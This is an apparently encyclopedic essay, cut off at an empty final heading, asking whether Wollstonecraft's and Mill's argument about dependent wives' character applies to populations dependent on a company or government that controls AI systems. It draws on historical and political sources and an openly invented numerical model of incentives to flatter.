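# How far Wollstonecraft's and Mill's argument about dependent wives applies to mass dependence on an AI controller

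## What does dependence do to character, according to Wollstonecraft and Mill?

A dependant is someone whose important goods another party can give or withhold, such as a child, a live-in servant, or a courtier who lives on a royal pension. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether this condition harms people when the other party treats them well. Two of the best-known arguments that it does are about English wives. Mary Wollstonecraft (1792), in *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*, claimed that a wife with nothing of her own learns cunning instead of virtue. John Stuart Mill (1869), in *The Subjection of Women*, attributed the same habits to what a wife could gain by pleasing her husband and to the upbringing that men had arranged for girls. Both thought that the arrangement harmed the husband's character too. The *character argument* is their shared claim that dependence on another's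 will damages the character of the dependant, and often of the power-holder, even when the power-holder is kind.

Each wife had her own master, with whom she shared a house and usually some affection. A company or government directing powerful AI systems would share neither with its millions of dependants. Whether Wollstonecraft's and Mill's argument also holds for them therefore depends largely on which features of marriage damaged character.

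### The wife in English law

When Wollstonecraft wrote, marriage took away most of a woman's legal existence, a condition lawyers called coverture. The jurist William Blackstone (1765), in a passage that Richard Keyser reprints as *William Blackstone on Marriage and Coverture*, gave the best-known summary, that husband and wife are "one person in law" and marriage suspends the wife's legal existence or merges it with his. She could sue only with her husband's agreement and in both their names. He could not make a contract with her, because that would have implied that she existed separately. In return he had to provide her with "necessaries" and pay any debts she ran up for them. Mill adds that whatever she earned or inherited became her husband's at once, that the children were legally his alone, and that if she left him she could take neither the property nor the children. Rich fathers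 got round some of this with settlements, which stopped a son-in-law from squandering a daughter's inheritance but did not give her control of it.

Blackstone was generalising, and Keyser warns that courts adjusted such principles in concrete cases. The law also changed between Wollstonecraft's book and Mill's. Kelly Hager's *Chipping Away at Coverture* highlights the Custody of Infants Act of 1839 and the Matrimonial Causes Act of 1857, which made divorce legal and first protected wives' property. Mill still found the wife's legal position in 1869 no better than a slave's, and Parliament did not let married women own their earnings until the following year. Mill added that he was describing the law and that most husbands behaved far better than it required, but the argument about character does not depend on husbands behaving badly.

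### Wollstonecraft on cunning

The central sentence comes in the ninth chapter, most of which concerns property and rank. Wollstonecraft writes that wives will be "cunning, mean, and selfish" as long as they are "absolutely dependent" on their husbands. She demands that a wife should not have to live on her husband's "bounty" while he is alive, or on his support after his death, rather than asking for kinder husbands. Because "bounty" implies generosity, her objection applies to wives of generous husbands as well as brutal ones.

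Wollstonecraft holds that people learn to use their faculties properly only by exercising them, and that they will not start until necessity makes them. Virtue likewise grows through doing one's duty to others. She also holds that duties presuppose rights, so whoever takes away a person's rights takes away her duties too. The law treated the husband as the responsible party and the wife, in Wollstonecraft's word, as a "cypher". Such a wife has few chances to practise virtue, and she cannot be generous because she owns nothing to give. She can still influence the man who decides, so if she is ambitious she has to govern him by "sinister tricks", using ordinary abilities that have no other outlet.

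Women learn this cunning before they marry. In the second chapter Wollstonecraft describes mothers who teach their daughters from infancy that a little cunning, a soft temper and "outward obedience" will get them a man's protection. The word "outward" implies that the appearance of obedience is enough. Men complained of women's cunning, yet writers on education gave women much the same advice as their mothers did. Wollstonecraft is hardest on the Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who by her account wanted a woman never to feel independent for a moment, and wanted fear to bring out her "natural" cunning.

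Wollstonecraft also had to show that circumstances, not sex, produce this character, so she looked for the same traits in men in comparable circumstances. Her fullest example is army officers, who go into the world young, with little knowledge and no settled principles, pick up polish from company, attend to their dress and are fond of dancing: "They were taught to please, and they only live to please." In the fourth chapter she turns to the rich. She quotes at length Adam Smith's portrait of the young nobleman who studies his own air and manner because everybody watches him, and thinks it fits ladies just as well. She also mentions the courtiers of France, whose character despotism had formed, and Louis XIV, who in her telling made it in each subject's interest to respect his station and support his power. Elsewhere she says women's ambition to charm resembles "the servility in absolute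 monarchies".

Wollstonecraft's comparisons vary in how much they prove. By her own description, officers and ladies share a shallow education and a life spent in company, but she says very little about whom the officers had to please or what they would lose by failing. The young nobleman is hardly a dependant at all. The courtiers are the closest parallel, since their fortunes did depend on the king's favour, but she gives them one sentence. She also had no way to separate the effects of dependence from those of idleness, wealth and bad schooling, and she often runs them together. Applying her argument elsewhere requires separating them, because a population that lived off AI systems could be idle without courting anyone, or well educated and busy and still spend much of its effort courting the people in charge.

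Wollstonecraft makes it fairly clear that she would replace dependence with mutual reliance, not solitude. The household she admires has a working father, a mother who nurses her own children, and enough money for books. She calls this couple "equally necessary and independent of each other", because each does a job on which the other relies. She objects to need that runs one way. She wants women outside such a household to have work, perhaps as physicians, farm managers or shopkeepers, so that they don't have to marry "for a support". She compares marrying for that reason to men taking government posts for the income.

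### Mill on obedience and sentiment

Mill takes up the subject in reply to defenders of the existing law, who said that women accept their husbands' rule voluntarily and that it is therefore quite unlike slavery or despotism. He answers that many women do protest, and that the acceptance of the rest proves little, because husbands have had means of producing it that no other masters had. Much of his first chapter describes those means.

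Mill notes that a king's subjects can conspire, while a wife lives under her master's eye, in closer intimacy with him than with any other wife. She cannot unite with other wives against him, and she has the strongest motives for seeking his favour. Political rulers buy off some opponents and frighten others, but Mill says each wife is in a permanent state of "bribery and intimidation combined", since the same man can reward her and make her miserable every day.

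Most slave-owners wanted work and relied on fear to get it, but Mill says men want women's "sentiments" as well as their obedience. All but the most brutish would like the woman closest to them to be a willing slave, even a favourite. Fear will not produce that, so men turned to education. Moralists told girls that it was their duty to live for others, and sentimental writers told them that it was their nature.

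Mill gives three conditions that made this education take hold. The sexes attract each other. The wife depends entirely on her husband, so that every privilege or pleasure she has is either his gift or depends on his will. And she can generally gain social standing, or any other object of ambition, only through him. Given these conditions, he says, it would be a miracle if being attractive to men had not become the "polar star" of a girl's upbringing. Men then took advantage of this by presenting meekness and the surrender of her will to a man as a large part of what made a woman attractive.

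Mill does not say what each condition contributes, but it can be inferred. Attraction makes it possible for the dependant to please the master, because she has something he wants. Entire dependence gives her a reason to do so. Closing every other route to ambition matters most for the talented, because a clever woman with a profession or a seat in Parliament could put her effort there instead. In his second chapter, Mill describes a form of dependence that leaves part of life outside the master's reach. He writes that hardly any slave is a slave at every minute, since most have a fixed task and, once it is done, some time of their own and a family life into which the master rarely intrudes. The comparison makes slavery look better than it was, but it still shows that a master does not shape the whole character of a person who has a life out of his sight.

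Mill uses an imagined history of ancient Rome and feudal Europe to argue that dependence can shape character in this way without any difference of sex. He supposes that every young plebeian, or Roman commoner, had made it his life's aim to win the personal favour of a patrician, and every young serf that of a lord. The prize was to live in the great man's house and have a share of his affections, and the most gifted could count on the best prizes. Once they had won, "a wall of brass" shut them off from every interest that did not centre on him. Mill suggests that the dependent and ruling classes would then be as different today as men and women are, and that almost everybody would take the difference for a fact of nature.

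Mill's story leaves out attraction between the sexes and the servile character appears anyway, so he clearly thought the mechanism could work outside marriage, and on a whole class of people. But the story still has much in common with marriage, because each plebeian has his own patrician, lives with him and wants his affection. A million people under a ruler they never meet are in a very different position. The story is also hypothetical, since serfs did not live like that, so it provides no evidence and its force depends on readers agreeing with Mill about what would have happened if they had.

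A passage later in the same chapter makes the argument harder to extend to a whole population. Mill says that no other class of dependants has had its character so entirely distorted by its masters as women have. Conquered and enslaved peoples were repressed more harshly, but their masters generally let alone whatever they did not crush, and it developed by its own laws. Men forced the growth of the traits they enjoyed in women and stunted the others, which Mill calls "hot-house" cultivation. If he is right, ordinary mass subjection did less to form character than marriage did, because the rulers of serfs and slaves did not care what their subjects felt. (He offers no support for the claim about slaves, and the exception for whatever the masters did crush is a large one.) Whether the argument extends to a large population would then depend on whether its ruler wanted anything beyond compliance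 and had the means to teach it.

He also describes a milder effect that needs no training. Looking up to someone, he says, is bad for sincerity. People are so afraid of losing ground in that person's opinion that even an upright character has "an unconscious tendency" to show its best side, or whichever side the superior most likes to see. His example is a father and son who love each other. The father often does not suspect things about his son that all the son's friends know, though the son is not cunning or after anything in particular. This is probably the most believable effect in the whole account, and also the least harmful.

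Mill discusses the manoeuvring that Wollstonecraft called cunning more fully in his second and fourth chapters. A wife may give up her own will, or persuade her husband that she has, and spend her life working on his feelings. Mill thinks that she will often succeed, and that her influence will often be bad because nobody has ever let her learn about the affairs she now meddles in. In politics, she knows what will bring in money or invitations but not which side is right. The law encourages this by giving her no rights, so in practice she is entitled to "what she can contrive to get". Mill later argues more generally that people with active minds will seek power over those who deny them liberty.

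Neither author thought that dependence did this to every wife. Mill believed that many couples, probably a great majority in the higher classes of England, lived as equals in spite of the law, and Wollstonecraft says she is leaving exceptions aside. Their claim is about a tendency, so a few examples of upright or servile dependants cannot settle it. Mill wrote that hardly any important subject had been studied so little as the formation of character, and that only conjecture was possible. He was criticising people who took women's servility to be natural, but the point also applies to his own account of upbringing. That account remains a plausible conjecture by a very good observer, with no comparable group of women outside the system to check it against.

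### Why extend the argument to AI

An *AI controller* is a person, company or government that directs the AI systems on which many other people depend. Examples would be a firm whose systems ran most of a country's hospitals and banks, or a government that used AI systems to allot everyone's income. An AI that rules without human direction is a separate case, though the philosopher Robert Sparrow has predicted that people would pander to such a ruler too.

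The argument about Georgian and Victorian marriage might carry over to a country in which AI systems do most of the work that people used to sell. The residents cannot strike, because nobody needs their labour. Their income comes from the AI controller, and perhaps their medical care and physical safety do too. They may live very comfortably, but their comforts are either gifts or dependent on a will that is not theirs, which is how Mill described the wife's privileges. Starting a trade or business, the ordinary way for people without connections to get ahead, may be impossible or need the controller's permission, which resembles Mill's condition about ambition. Wollstonecraft admired the household in which each side is necessary to the other, but this controller can do without the residents. Whether or not such a country is likely, a milder version, with several controllers and some paid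 work left, would raise the same questions to a lesser degree.

Wollstonecraft and Mill both extended the argument beyond wives themselves. Wollstonecraft described the British politics of her day as a system of "multiplying dependents", in which a war was a welcome source of patronage for the minister, and she thought that distinctions of rank divided the whole world into voluptuous tyrants and "cunning envious dependents". She saw wives as the worst-placed members of a large class of dependents, because a man could sometimes find a way out and a woman almost never could. Mill moved from wives to whole peoples in one short sentence, while discussing what it is like to have somebody else manage one's affairs.

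### Ingratiation, disuse and domination

Complaints about dependence tend to mix up several things, and the case of AI is hard to think about until they are separated. *Ingratiation* is conduct meant to win the favour of someone who has power over you, such as flattery, feigned agreement or displays of loyalty. *Disuse of faculties* is the weakening of judgement and initiative in people who have everything decided for them. A courtier at Versailles could be very ingratiating without losing his faculties, because pleasing the king kept him alert, well informed and busy. An heir whose trustees arrange his whole life has nobody to flatter, but he may end up unable to run a household.

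The two books describe both harms, cunning and the disuse of one's faculties. Wollstonecraft writes about cunning wives, and also about heirs to great property, "swathed from their birth", who seldom exert body or mind and become listless. Mill says that after disease, poverty and guilt, nothing spoils life so much as the lack of a worthy outlet for one's active faculties, and he points to men who retire from business with plenty of money and sink into boredom and early death. He also gives an example that involves large numbers of people, charity that takes "the care of people's lives out of their own hands", which he thinks wears away their self-respect, self-help and self-control. This passage clearly describes disuse without any flattery of benefactors, but his only evidence is the experience of women who administered relief, and the view that unearned help demoralises the poor was common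 among comfortable people of his time.

The two harms call for different remedies. A fixed rule about what each person receives would remove the reason to flatter the controller, but it wouldn't get people to use their judgement. Letting people make real decisions would do that, though they could go on flattering the controller as before if it still had to approve each decision.

Another position is that dependence is wrong in itself, whatever it does to anybody's character. The contemporary philosopher Philip Pettit has the most influential version. He defines *domination* as being subject to another agent's unchecked power to interfere in one's basic choices, whether or not the agent uses it. On this definition, even the wife of the kindest man in England in 1792 lived under domination. Mill comes near to this view when he complains that the husband may recall any concession "at his mere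 pleasure" and without warning, and that freedom held so precariously is not worth much. He also says that a grown man would resent a tutor who managed his affairs faultlessly, because being shut out of the decision is itself the greatest grievance, and that it is "the same with nations." But he gives this example while listing the gains in happiness that women would get from freedom, so he is arguing that exclusion hurts, and not quite that it would be wrong even if it hurt nobody.

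The character argument, by contrast, is a claim about cause and effect, and it could turn out false. If people who had depended on an AI controller for thirty years were as candid and capable as anyone else, that would count heavily against the character argument but would not affect the charge of domination.

### A rough model of the incentive to ingratiate

Neither author put any of this in figures. The model here is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. It covers ingratiation only, and its use is to show which features of a situation push people towards it:

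incentive to ingratiate = stake × discretion × visibility × responsiveness

| Factor | Meaning | Wife | Subject of a distant monarch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake (0 to 100) | How much of what the dependant needs or wants lies in the power-holder's hands | 90 | 50 |
| Discretion (0 to 1) | How far the power-holder's will, and not a fixed rule, decides what the dependant gets | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Visibility (0 to 1) | How likely it is that whoever decides will notice this one dependant's conduct | 1 | 0.01 |
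| Responsiveness (0 to 1) | How far being pleased changes the decision | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Incentive | Product of the four | 40.5 | 0.125 |

The wife's figures are loosely based on the two books. Her stake is 90 because nearly everything she has comes through her husband. Discretion is slightly below 1 because the law obliged him to provide necessaries, so she did not have to charm him for those. Visibility is 1 because she lives where he can observe her. Responsiveness is the most arbitrary of the four. Mill thought that a wife's charms worked powerfully on some husbands and hardly at all on others, and that they faded in any case, so 0.5 is a guess for an average husband. The monarch also gets 0.5, on the assumption that flattery affects kings about as much as husbands. His subjects get much of what they have from their own fields and families, and custom or law fixes part of what the crown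 can give or take. He is unlikely ever to notice a particular subject.

The factors multiply because the incentive disappears if any one of them is zero. You have no reason to perform for a power-holder who cannot see you, however much of your life he controls, or for one who sees you perfectly well but is bound by a fixed rule. With these numbers, the wife's incentive is 324 times the subject's, with visibility contributing a factor of 100 and stake and discretion 1.8 each. The particular ratio means nothing, since the inputs are made up. But under most reasonable changes to them, visibility remains the largest difference between the wife's case and the subject's.

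The model leaves out a lot, including love. A wife who is fond of her husband will try to please him for his own sake, and her score is 40.5 whether she acts from fondness or calculation. Fondness and calculation are not always separate. Mill remarks that people feel their most devoted gratitude towards those who could crush them and choose not to, and such gratitude is sincere. The model also leaves out how unpleasant flattery can be, which for a proud person can outweigh a large incentive.

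The model also leaves out habit. If the husband tires of his wife and his responsiveness falls from 0.5 to 0.1, her incentive drops to 8.1, and on the model she should give up most of her efforts and turn to something else. But Wollstonecraft argued that marriage does not undo the habits of a lifetime, and that a woman educated only to please will try to please other men once her husband stops noticing. The model leaves out upbringing too. Mothers teach girls cunning years before there is a husband whose discretion or responsiveness the girls could estimate. A formula about incentives does not explain how this teaching and repetition turn conduct into character, since someone could in principle flatter a master for decades purely as a tactic and keep her own mind intact.

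The four factors also have to be the dependant's own estimates, because people act on what they believe about their situation. If the distant monarch's subject wrongly thinks the king has informers in every village, he might put visibility at 0.5 when it is really 0.01. The king's actual attention has not changed, but the subject's perceived incentive is now 6.25 instead of 0.125, fifty times higher, so he will take care over what he says at the inn. Conversely, a wife who wrongly believes that nothing will move her husband will not try.

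## Does the argument need love and intimacy?

The most obvious difference between a husband and an AI controller is that the husband usually wants his wife to love him. Someone who thinks this defeats the character argument can cite Mill, who says that women are "in a position different from all other subject classes" because their masters want more from them than service. On this view, wives became ingratiating because their husbands enjoyed affection and lived close enough to notice whether they were getting it. An AI controller doesn't live with its dependants, and it may not even need their labour, as a slave-owner needed his slaves' labour. Mill also says that people most desire power over those nearest to them, whose independence is most likely to interfere with their own preferences, and a controller has little reason to mind what a distant stranger thinks or does. If this is right,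 the servile character came from marriage and not from dependence. People already depend on reservoirs for water without feeling any need to charm them, and those who got everything from a distant controller might feel no more need to charm it.

The objection reads more into Mill's remark than he says. He makes it while explaining why women were unlikely to rebel together, and he lists husbands' wish for affection alongside other causes, such as wives' inability to band together. Attraction is also only one of his three conditions for the success of girls' training in meekness, and the other two are about dependence. But we cannot tell from this how much ingratiation would survive in a population that had the dependence without the affection. To answer that, we need to look at what intimacy does in a marriage, because some of its effects encourage ingratiation and others discourage it.

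### What a husband's closeness does

Closeness makes the husband want to be loved. Bare obedience will hurt a husband who wants what Mill calls "a favourite", so his wife has to seem glad to obey, whereas a landlord who wants only his rent doesn't care whether his tenant seems glad to pay it. In the rough model of the incentive to ingratiate, the husband's wish to be loved raises responsiveness.

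A wife also learns her husband's moods from being close to him. After ten years she knows that he is generous after dinner and best left alone on the day the bills arrive, so she can time her requests. The model leaves out this learning, because in it the dependant already knows what will please. Someone who has never met the power-holder may have just as strong a motive to please but has to guess how, and will probably fall back on general praise that is unlikely to offend.

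Both effects encourage ingratiation, but closeness also restrains the husband. In his second chapter, Mill lists what "tempers the corrupting effects of the power": the affection that grows over the years, the couple's common interest in their children and (within limits) against outsiders, and the wife's importance to her husband's daily comfort. He adds the influence people gain over anyone they live with, partly by entreaty and partly by the "insensible contagion" of their feelings. He thinks feelings and interests temper the impulse to tyranny in most men, and that the tie to a wife is by far the strongest example.

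The dependants of an AI controller would have little of this protection. They could not count on affection built up over years of shared life. Some common interests would remain, since a government that runs its country through AI systems may fear invasion or an epidemic as much as its people do. But the controller's comfort would depend much less on its dependants if machines supplied it. Only a few people would have the influence that comes from being near the controller, such as the friends, family and senior staff of whoever runs the company or the ministry.

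Residents under a distant controller would also lose a way to retaliate. Mill grants that a wife can make her husband's life extremely uncomfortable, though he thinks this works best against the mildest husbands and that amiable wives cannot do it. Residents do not live with the controller, so being rude about it would not make anyone's home life uncomfortable.

Distance has advantages too, because a controller who never meets the dependants cannot take out a bad temper on them in person. Mill says that even quite ordinary men keep their violent and sulky side for people who cannot resist them, and that a man's wife is the one person "whom he has always present". He thinks this constant presence brings out selfishness that a man would have had to repress anywhere else. Affection did not always give much protection either. Mill says that many husbands cared for their wives and children only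 as parts of their own "interests and belongings", and sacrificed the family's happiness to their own smallest preferences.

Losing intimacy therefore removes petty bullying and weakens both the motive to ingratiate and the means of doing it well, but it also removes pity. A husband who refused to pay for a doctor would have to watch his wife being ill, whereas a controller that cut a region's medical spending by a fifth might see only a lower figure in a table. The good and bad effects of closeness are hard to separate. A husband listens to his wife because he is fond of her and she is there, whether she is wheedling him into buying a carriage or pleading with him to send for the doctor.

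People outside a marriage may gain when the husband listens less to his wife. Mill thought a wife's influence made a kind husband's conduct outside the family worse about as often as better. A controller with no favourites might likewise treat a million people more evenly than one that was attached to some of them.

The damage to the power-holder's own character probably depends only partly on closeness. The domestic vices need someone at hand who gives way every day. But Mill also describes "self-worship", the habit of treating one's own will as a law for other people, and says that "all privileged persons, and all privileged classes, have had it". He offers no evidence for this sweeping claim, but he does not mention love or a shared house in making it.

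### The paid companion

Wollstonecraft had described a dependant with no affection to hope for in her 1787 book on the education of daughters, published five years before the *Vindication*. One chapter concerns women with a fashionable upbringing and no money. They had few ways to earn a living, and one was to become a "humble companion", who lived with a richer woman and kept her company. Wollstonecraft had held such a post herself. She writes that companions who live with strangers find them so tyrannical that the employers' own relations cannot bear to live with them, even when they expect to inherit a fortune. The companion ranks above the servants, who treat her as a spy, and in company her superiors keep reminding her that she is not one of them. She cannot become a favourite unless she stoops to "mean flattery", and she must "wear a cheerful face, or be dismissed".

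This case involves no love, marriage or sexual attraction, but the companion still flatters her employer. Vanity or loneliness is enough to make the employer enjoy hearing that her singing is still very fine, even if she neither loves the companion nor wants the companion's love. If we give the companion an invented stake of 70, set discretion and visibility to 1, and keep responsiveness at 0.5, the model, which has no term for affection, gives 35, a little below the wife's 40.5.

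The relations have a fortune to gain and still stay away, presumably because they have enough to live on without it. The companion stays for a much smaller reward because she has few other ways to feed herself, so she has more at stake than they do.

In the same chapter Wollstonecraft describes a governess whose employer, the children's mother, continually finds fault to prove that she is not ignorant herself. The mother is displeased if her children do not improve, but angry if the governess uses the methods that would improve them. A governess who wants to keep her place may therefore have to please the mother by teaching badly. If so, dependence can spoil a person's work as well as her manners, even when no affection is involved.

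There are reasons not to rely too heavily on these pages. Wollstonecraft was warning extravagant parents what might happen to their daughters, and she says much more about how the companion suffers than about how dependence changes her. Her view of dependence was also milder in 1787 than it later became. She called reliance on another person's caprice "a very bitter corrective", but she thought that God had designed life as a training in virtue and that such trials could improve people who reflected on them. This does not flatly contradict the *Vindication*. The companion has a formed mind before she becomes dependent and knows that her employer is humiliating her, whereas the wife in the later book has been learning to please since infancy. If that difference matters, adults who became dependent on an AI controller might feign cheerfulness and resent it, as the companion does, while their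 children might grow up more like the wife.

The companion still lives in her employer's house, however. Her case shows that affection is dispensable, but it cannot show that nearness is.

### Public love for a distant ruler

Some rulers have demanded displays of affection from people they never met. Hafez al-Assad ruled Syria for about thirty years, until 2000. His image was everywhere, and official rhetoric called him the "father", the "gallant knight" and the country's "premier pharmacist", as the political scientist Lisa Wedeen recounts in *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999). "Father" is a family title, but most Syrians knew him only from his portraits.

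Wedeen did two and a half years of field research in Syria, on visits between 1985 and 1996. She lived in the women's dormitories of the University of Damascus, in Palestinian refugee camps and in several neighbourhoods of the capital. She held open-ended interviews with more than 100 people, including government officials, peasants, school teachers, sports coaches, film directors and dissidents. Her earlier article, *Acting “As If”* (1998), opens with a story from this research. A high-ranking officer visited a regiment and ordered the soldiers to recount their dreams of the night before. One had climbed ladders of fire to kiss the leader's image in the sky. Another had seen the leader crush the sun in his hands and then light up the sky with his own face. The others followed in the same style until a soldier whom Wedeen calls M said that he had seen his mother as a prostitute in the officer's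 bedroom. M was beaten and discharged, and later explained that he had meant his country was a whore.

Wedeen heard this story from a close friend of M's and describes it as alleged, so some details may be embellished. If it is roughly accurate, the officer was demanding sentiments in Mill's sense, since a report of a dream has no military use. He also had no way to check the reports, and it is hard to imagine that he believed them.

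This fits Wedeen's main finding. She reports that most Syrians, including people who produced the official rhetoric, did not believe it. She argues that the regime cared less about belief than about making citizens "act as if" they were willing parties to the cult, and that it gained power by doing so. This could work because an absurd compliment is better evidence of obedience than a plausible one. Someone who calls the president a capable statesman may simply think so, but hardly anyone would call him the country's leading pharmacist without a reason to please or fear the authorities. Everyone who hears the absurd compliment also learns that the speaker will conform, and so has less reason to expect others to join in refusing.

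Wedeen's interviews cannot show what percentage of people were believers. She talked to a wide range of people, but those willing to confide in a foreign researcher may have been more sceptical than their neighbours. The exact share matters little here, because many people performed love for a ruler they did not love, and his government kept requiring it.

The bigger difficulty is that the Syrian regime was frightening. M's fellow soldiers may have acted more from fear than ingratiation, wanting nothing from Assad except to avoid what happened to M. The people who wrote the rhetoric for a living are a better example of ingratiation, if their careers depended on it. The regiment's story has plenty of the intimidation Mill saw in marriage but little of the bribery. So although the case is good evidence that a ruler can get displays of affection from strangers, it is only weak evidence that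 a kind controller would.

The Syrian case also separates Wollstonecraft from Mill. The mothers Wollstonecraft describes taught their daughters "outward obedience", which is what Wedeen found in Syria. The husbands Mill describes wanted a willing slave and used education to get one. By that standard the cult failed, because Syrians kept enough independence of mind to turn its symbols against the regime, as when M used the form of the loyal dream to insult the officer. Years of saying things they did not believe may still have made Syrians less candid at home or at work, since a person can see through a ritual and still pick up the habit of lying.

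Praise of this kind tends to grow, which helps to explain the ladders of fire. The political theorist Xavier Márquez, who studies leader cults, calls this "flattery inflation". It needs only a comparison between dependants. Suppose that ten officials send the president a birthday greeting every year, and that the one who seems least enthusiastic risks losing his job. In the first year "our great leader" is safe. The following year a nervous official writes "the greatest leader in our history", which makes the other nine seem less enthusiastic. By the third year all ten are writing it, so it no longer protects anybody and someone has to go further. None of them needs to love the president or believe the praise. Nor does the president need to ask for it, provided that somebody in his office notices who lags behind. Here competition between dependants drives the flattery, as a husband's wish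 for affection did in marriage.

A distant ruler may also win sincere affection. Mill notes that Greek and Roman slaves commonly died under torture rather than betray their masters, and that in the Roman civil wars wives and slaves were heroically loyal while sons were often treacherous. He concludes that intense attachments flourish best under the most atrocious institutions, and attributes this to the gratitude people feel when someone spares them. He suggests that such gratitude plays a large part in religious devotion, and that people thank Heaven more warmly when they see others to whom it has been less merciful. Many believers would reject this account of their faith, and Mill does not argue for it. But hundreds of millions of people love God, an unseen power on which they think everything depends, without the shared household of a marriage.

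An AI controller that treated its dependants well could perhaps inspire something similar, with or without AI companions to make it seem closer. Sincere gratitude differs from ingratiation because the grateful person isn't trying to gain anything by it, but it might still make people poor judges of the controller. Someone who feels thankful every morning that their income has arrived is unlikely to ask whether it should be larger, or why one party should be able to stop it. Mill thinks such attachments do not justify the arrangement that produces them, and he makes this point about slavery and absolute monarchy as well as marriage.

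### Courting a patron

If people can have reasons to please that have nothing to do with fear, we need a way to tell whether someone's deference is a symptom of domination. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) relies on what he calls the eyeball test. On this test, people have enough security when they can look others in the eye without any good reason for fear or deference that comes from the others' power to interfere in their basic choices. In a footnote, he adds that a person may instead have good reason to defer from "a wish to win the other's affection or patronage", and that such reasons are irrelevant to the test. A suitor who laughs at bad jokes and a novelist who charms a rich admirer are both deferring, but that alone doesn't mean anyone is dominating them.

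The English wife of 1792 had both kinds of reason to please her husband. He could take her earnings and keep her children from her, so she had good reason to defer to his power. She might also have wanted him to love her, a reason that Pettit's test sets aside. Both motives would have led to the same behaviour, so her ingratiation, however conspicuous, is not a measure of how far he dominated her. A lack of deference does not show that someone is free of domination either, since Pettit notes in the same footnote that a brave or defiant person may show none despite having good reason to.

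In principle, we could separate the motives by giving the wife her own earnings, custody of her children and the right to leave, then seeing how much of her deference disappeared. The rest would come from love or habit, and Wollstonecraft would have expected habit to account for a good deal of it. This distinction matters less to the argument about character than to the complaint about domination. A woman who spends her life seeking a man's affection may become cunning and insincere even if he has no power to interfere with her. So some of what Mill and Wollstonecraft deplored in wives came from wanting love and was not a matter of domination.

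Dependence on an AI controller would involve less love and more patronage, and it can be hard to tell a patron from a dominator. Pettit's example of a dominator is an employer who could fire an employee for speaking out about the government, even if that never happens. A patron who declines to give a present seems different. Which of these the controller resembles depends on what it can take away. Suppose residents have a right to 1,000 a month that the controller cannot alter, and it can also give them a bonus of 200 if it chooses. Someone who flatters the controller for the bonus is in roughly the novelist's position. If the controller can stop the whole 1,200 whenever it likes, the resident is in the employee's position, and every choice that costs money depends on the controller's goodwill. The character argument predicts some flattery in both cases, but less where the 1,000 is guaranteed,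 because less is at stake. Wollstonecraft's companion is in the employee's position, since her mistress can put her out of the house for looking sad.

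## Does it need one master for each dependant?

Flattering a controller for a bonus makes sense only if the controller might notice. A wife who lived, as Mill put it, "under the very eye" of her master could assume he would notice, and she could not combine with other wives against him. Wollstonecraft's paid companion also lived alone with one employer. An AI controller might have ten million dependants. They seem safer than the wife because the controller cannot keep track of so many people, and because they could combine against it.

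Mill thought a single ruler's power was weaker than husbands' power over their wives. Under an absolute monarchy, he wrote, one person enjoys the power and "literally all the rest" suffer from it, so almost nobody has a private reason to defend it. Every man who had a wife or expected to have one shared in husbands' power, the poorest labourer as much as the nobleman. Mill concluded that men's rule over women was bound to outlast every other form of unjust authority. But he also noted that absolute monarchy still existed, or had only just ended, in every great European nation except England, so a power with few natural supporters can last a long time.

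### What subjects say to each other

James C. Scott's *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990) is the best-known account of what subordinates gain from each other's company. Scott, a political scientist, draws on slavery, serfdom, caste and his own fieldwork in a Malaysian village, where the poor talked one way in front of the rich and another way among themselves. He calls the open exchange between subordinates and the powerful the "public transcript", and what subordinates say when the powerful can't hear them the "hidden transcript". Slaves in the American South met secretly in the woods to pray for freedom, and European labourers complained about their landlords in alehouses. There they could find out that others agreed with them, and keep alive their own idea of how a master ought to behave.

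If Scott is right, most deference is acting, and the actor's judgement survives. That counts against Mill's picture of a character wholly distorted by its masters. It counts much less against Wollstonecraft, because the peasant in the proverb is very good at the "outward obedience" that mothers taught their daughters. Scott admires this as resistance, whereas Wollstonecraft would probably have called it cunning. They may well be describing the same conduct and disagreeing about whether it harms the person.

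Scott's evidence has an obvious weakness. Secret talk leaves few records, and those that exist come from people who had something rebellious to say. We cannot learn from these records how many serfs praised their lord at the alehouse as well as to his face.

Scott partly agrees with Mill about women. He remarks that women's subordination has usually been more personal and intimate than that of serfs or slaves, so imagining a wholly separate life took a more radical step. He also allows that subordinates might sincerely accept their position if the powerful isolated them from each other and watched them closely. His example is the Korean War prison camps, where captors broke up prisoners' friendships, planted informers and controlled the mail. Lords could not control ordinary subjects in this way because they could not listen in every alehouse.

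### Three seconds for each person

A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so a ruler who spent every second of it reading about ten million subjects would have about three seconds for each. In a working year of 2,000 hours, the ruler would have about 0.7 seconds for each.

Rulers have long got round this limit by hiring people. Giving each of ten million residents one hour of attention a year would take 5,000 officials working 2,000 hours each, which is well within the means of a modern state. Reading everything the residents write and say to officials or each other would be much harder. Suppose each resident produces 500,000 words a year in messages, forms and recorded calls. At 250 words a minute, one person's words take 33 hours to read, so the state would need about 167,000 full-time readers. The East German secret police had around 90,000 staff and even more informers for some 16 million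 people, and still had to choose whom to watch. The ruler could also look at only a few of the readers' summaries, so a dull and harmless resident could reasonably expect that nobody important would ever hear of him.

AI systems remove most of this expense. If a system can read a million words for one dollar, reading each resident's 500,000 words costs 50 cents, or five million dollars for the whole population. Even at ten times this assumed price, the bill would be tiny next to the wages of 167,000 people. If the system can also act on what it finds, by adjusting a payment or moving an application down the list, nobody has to read the summaries, so the ruler's three seconds matter very little.

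In the rough model of the incentive to ingratiate, the subject of a distant monarch scored only 0.125, mainly because his visibility was 0.01. If a system reads every file and visibility rises to 1, with his other numbers unchanged, the incentive rises a hundredfold:

50 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 12.5

That is still less than a third of the wife's 40.5, because the subject has less at stake and the monarch has less discretion. In a country where nobody needs people's labour, the residents' stake might be 90 and the controller's discretion 0.9, the same as in the wife's case. The residents' incentive would then also be 40.5, even though none of them had met the controller.

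A visibility of 1 is an upper limit, because only conduct that reaches the decision counts. A system that reads bank statements to catch fraud will not notice a loyal letter to a newspaper. Secret monitoring gives nobody a reason to flatter until news of it leaks. Software can also read only what somebody has recorded. Two neighbours can still leave their phones at home and talk on a walk, as Scott's slaves went to the woods, although a government that tracked phones might find this suspicious.

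### Who already watches individuals

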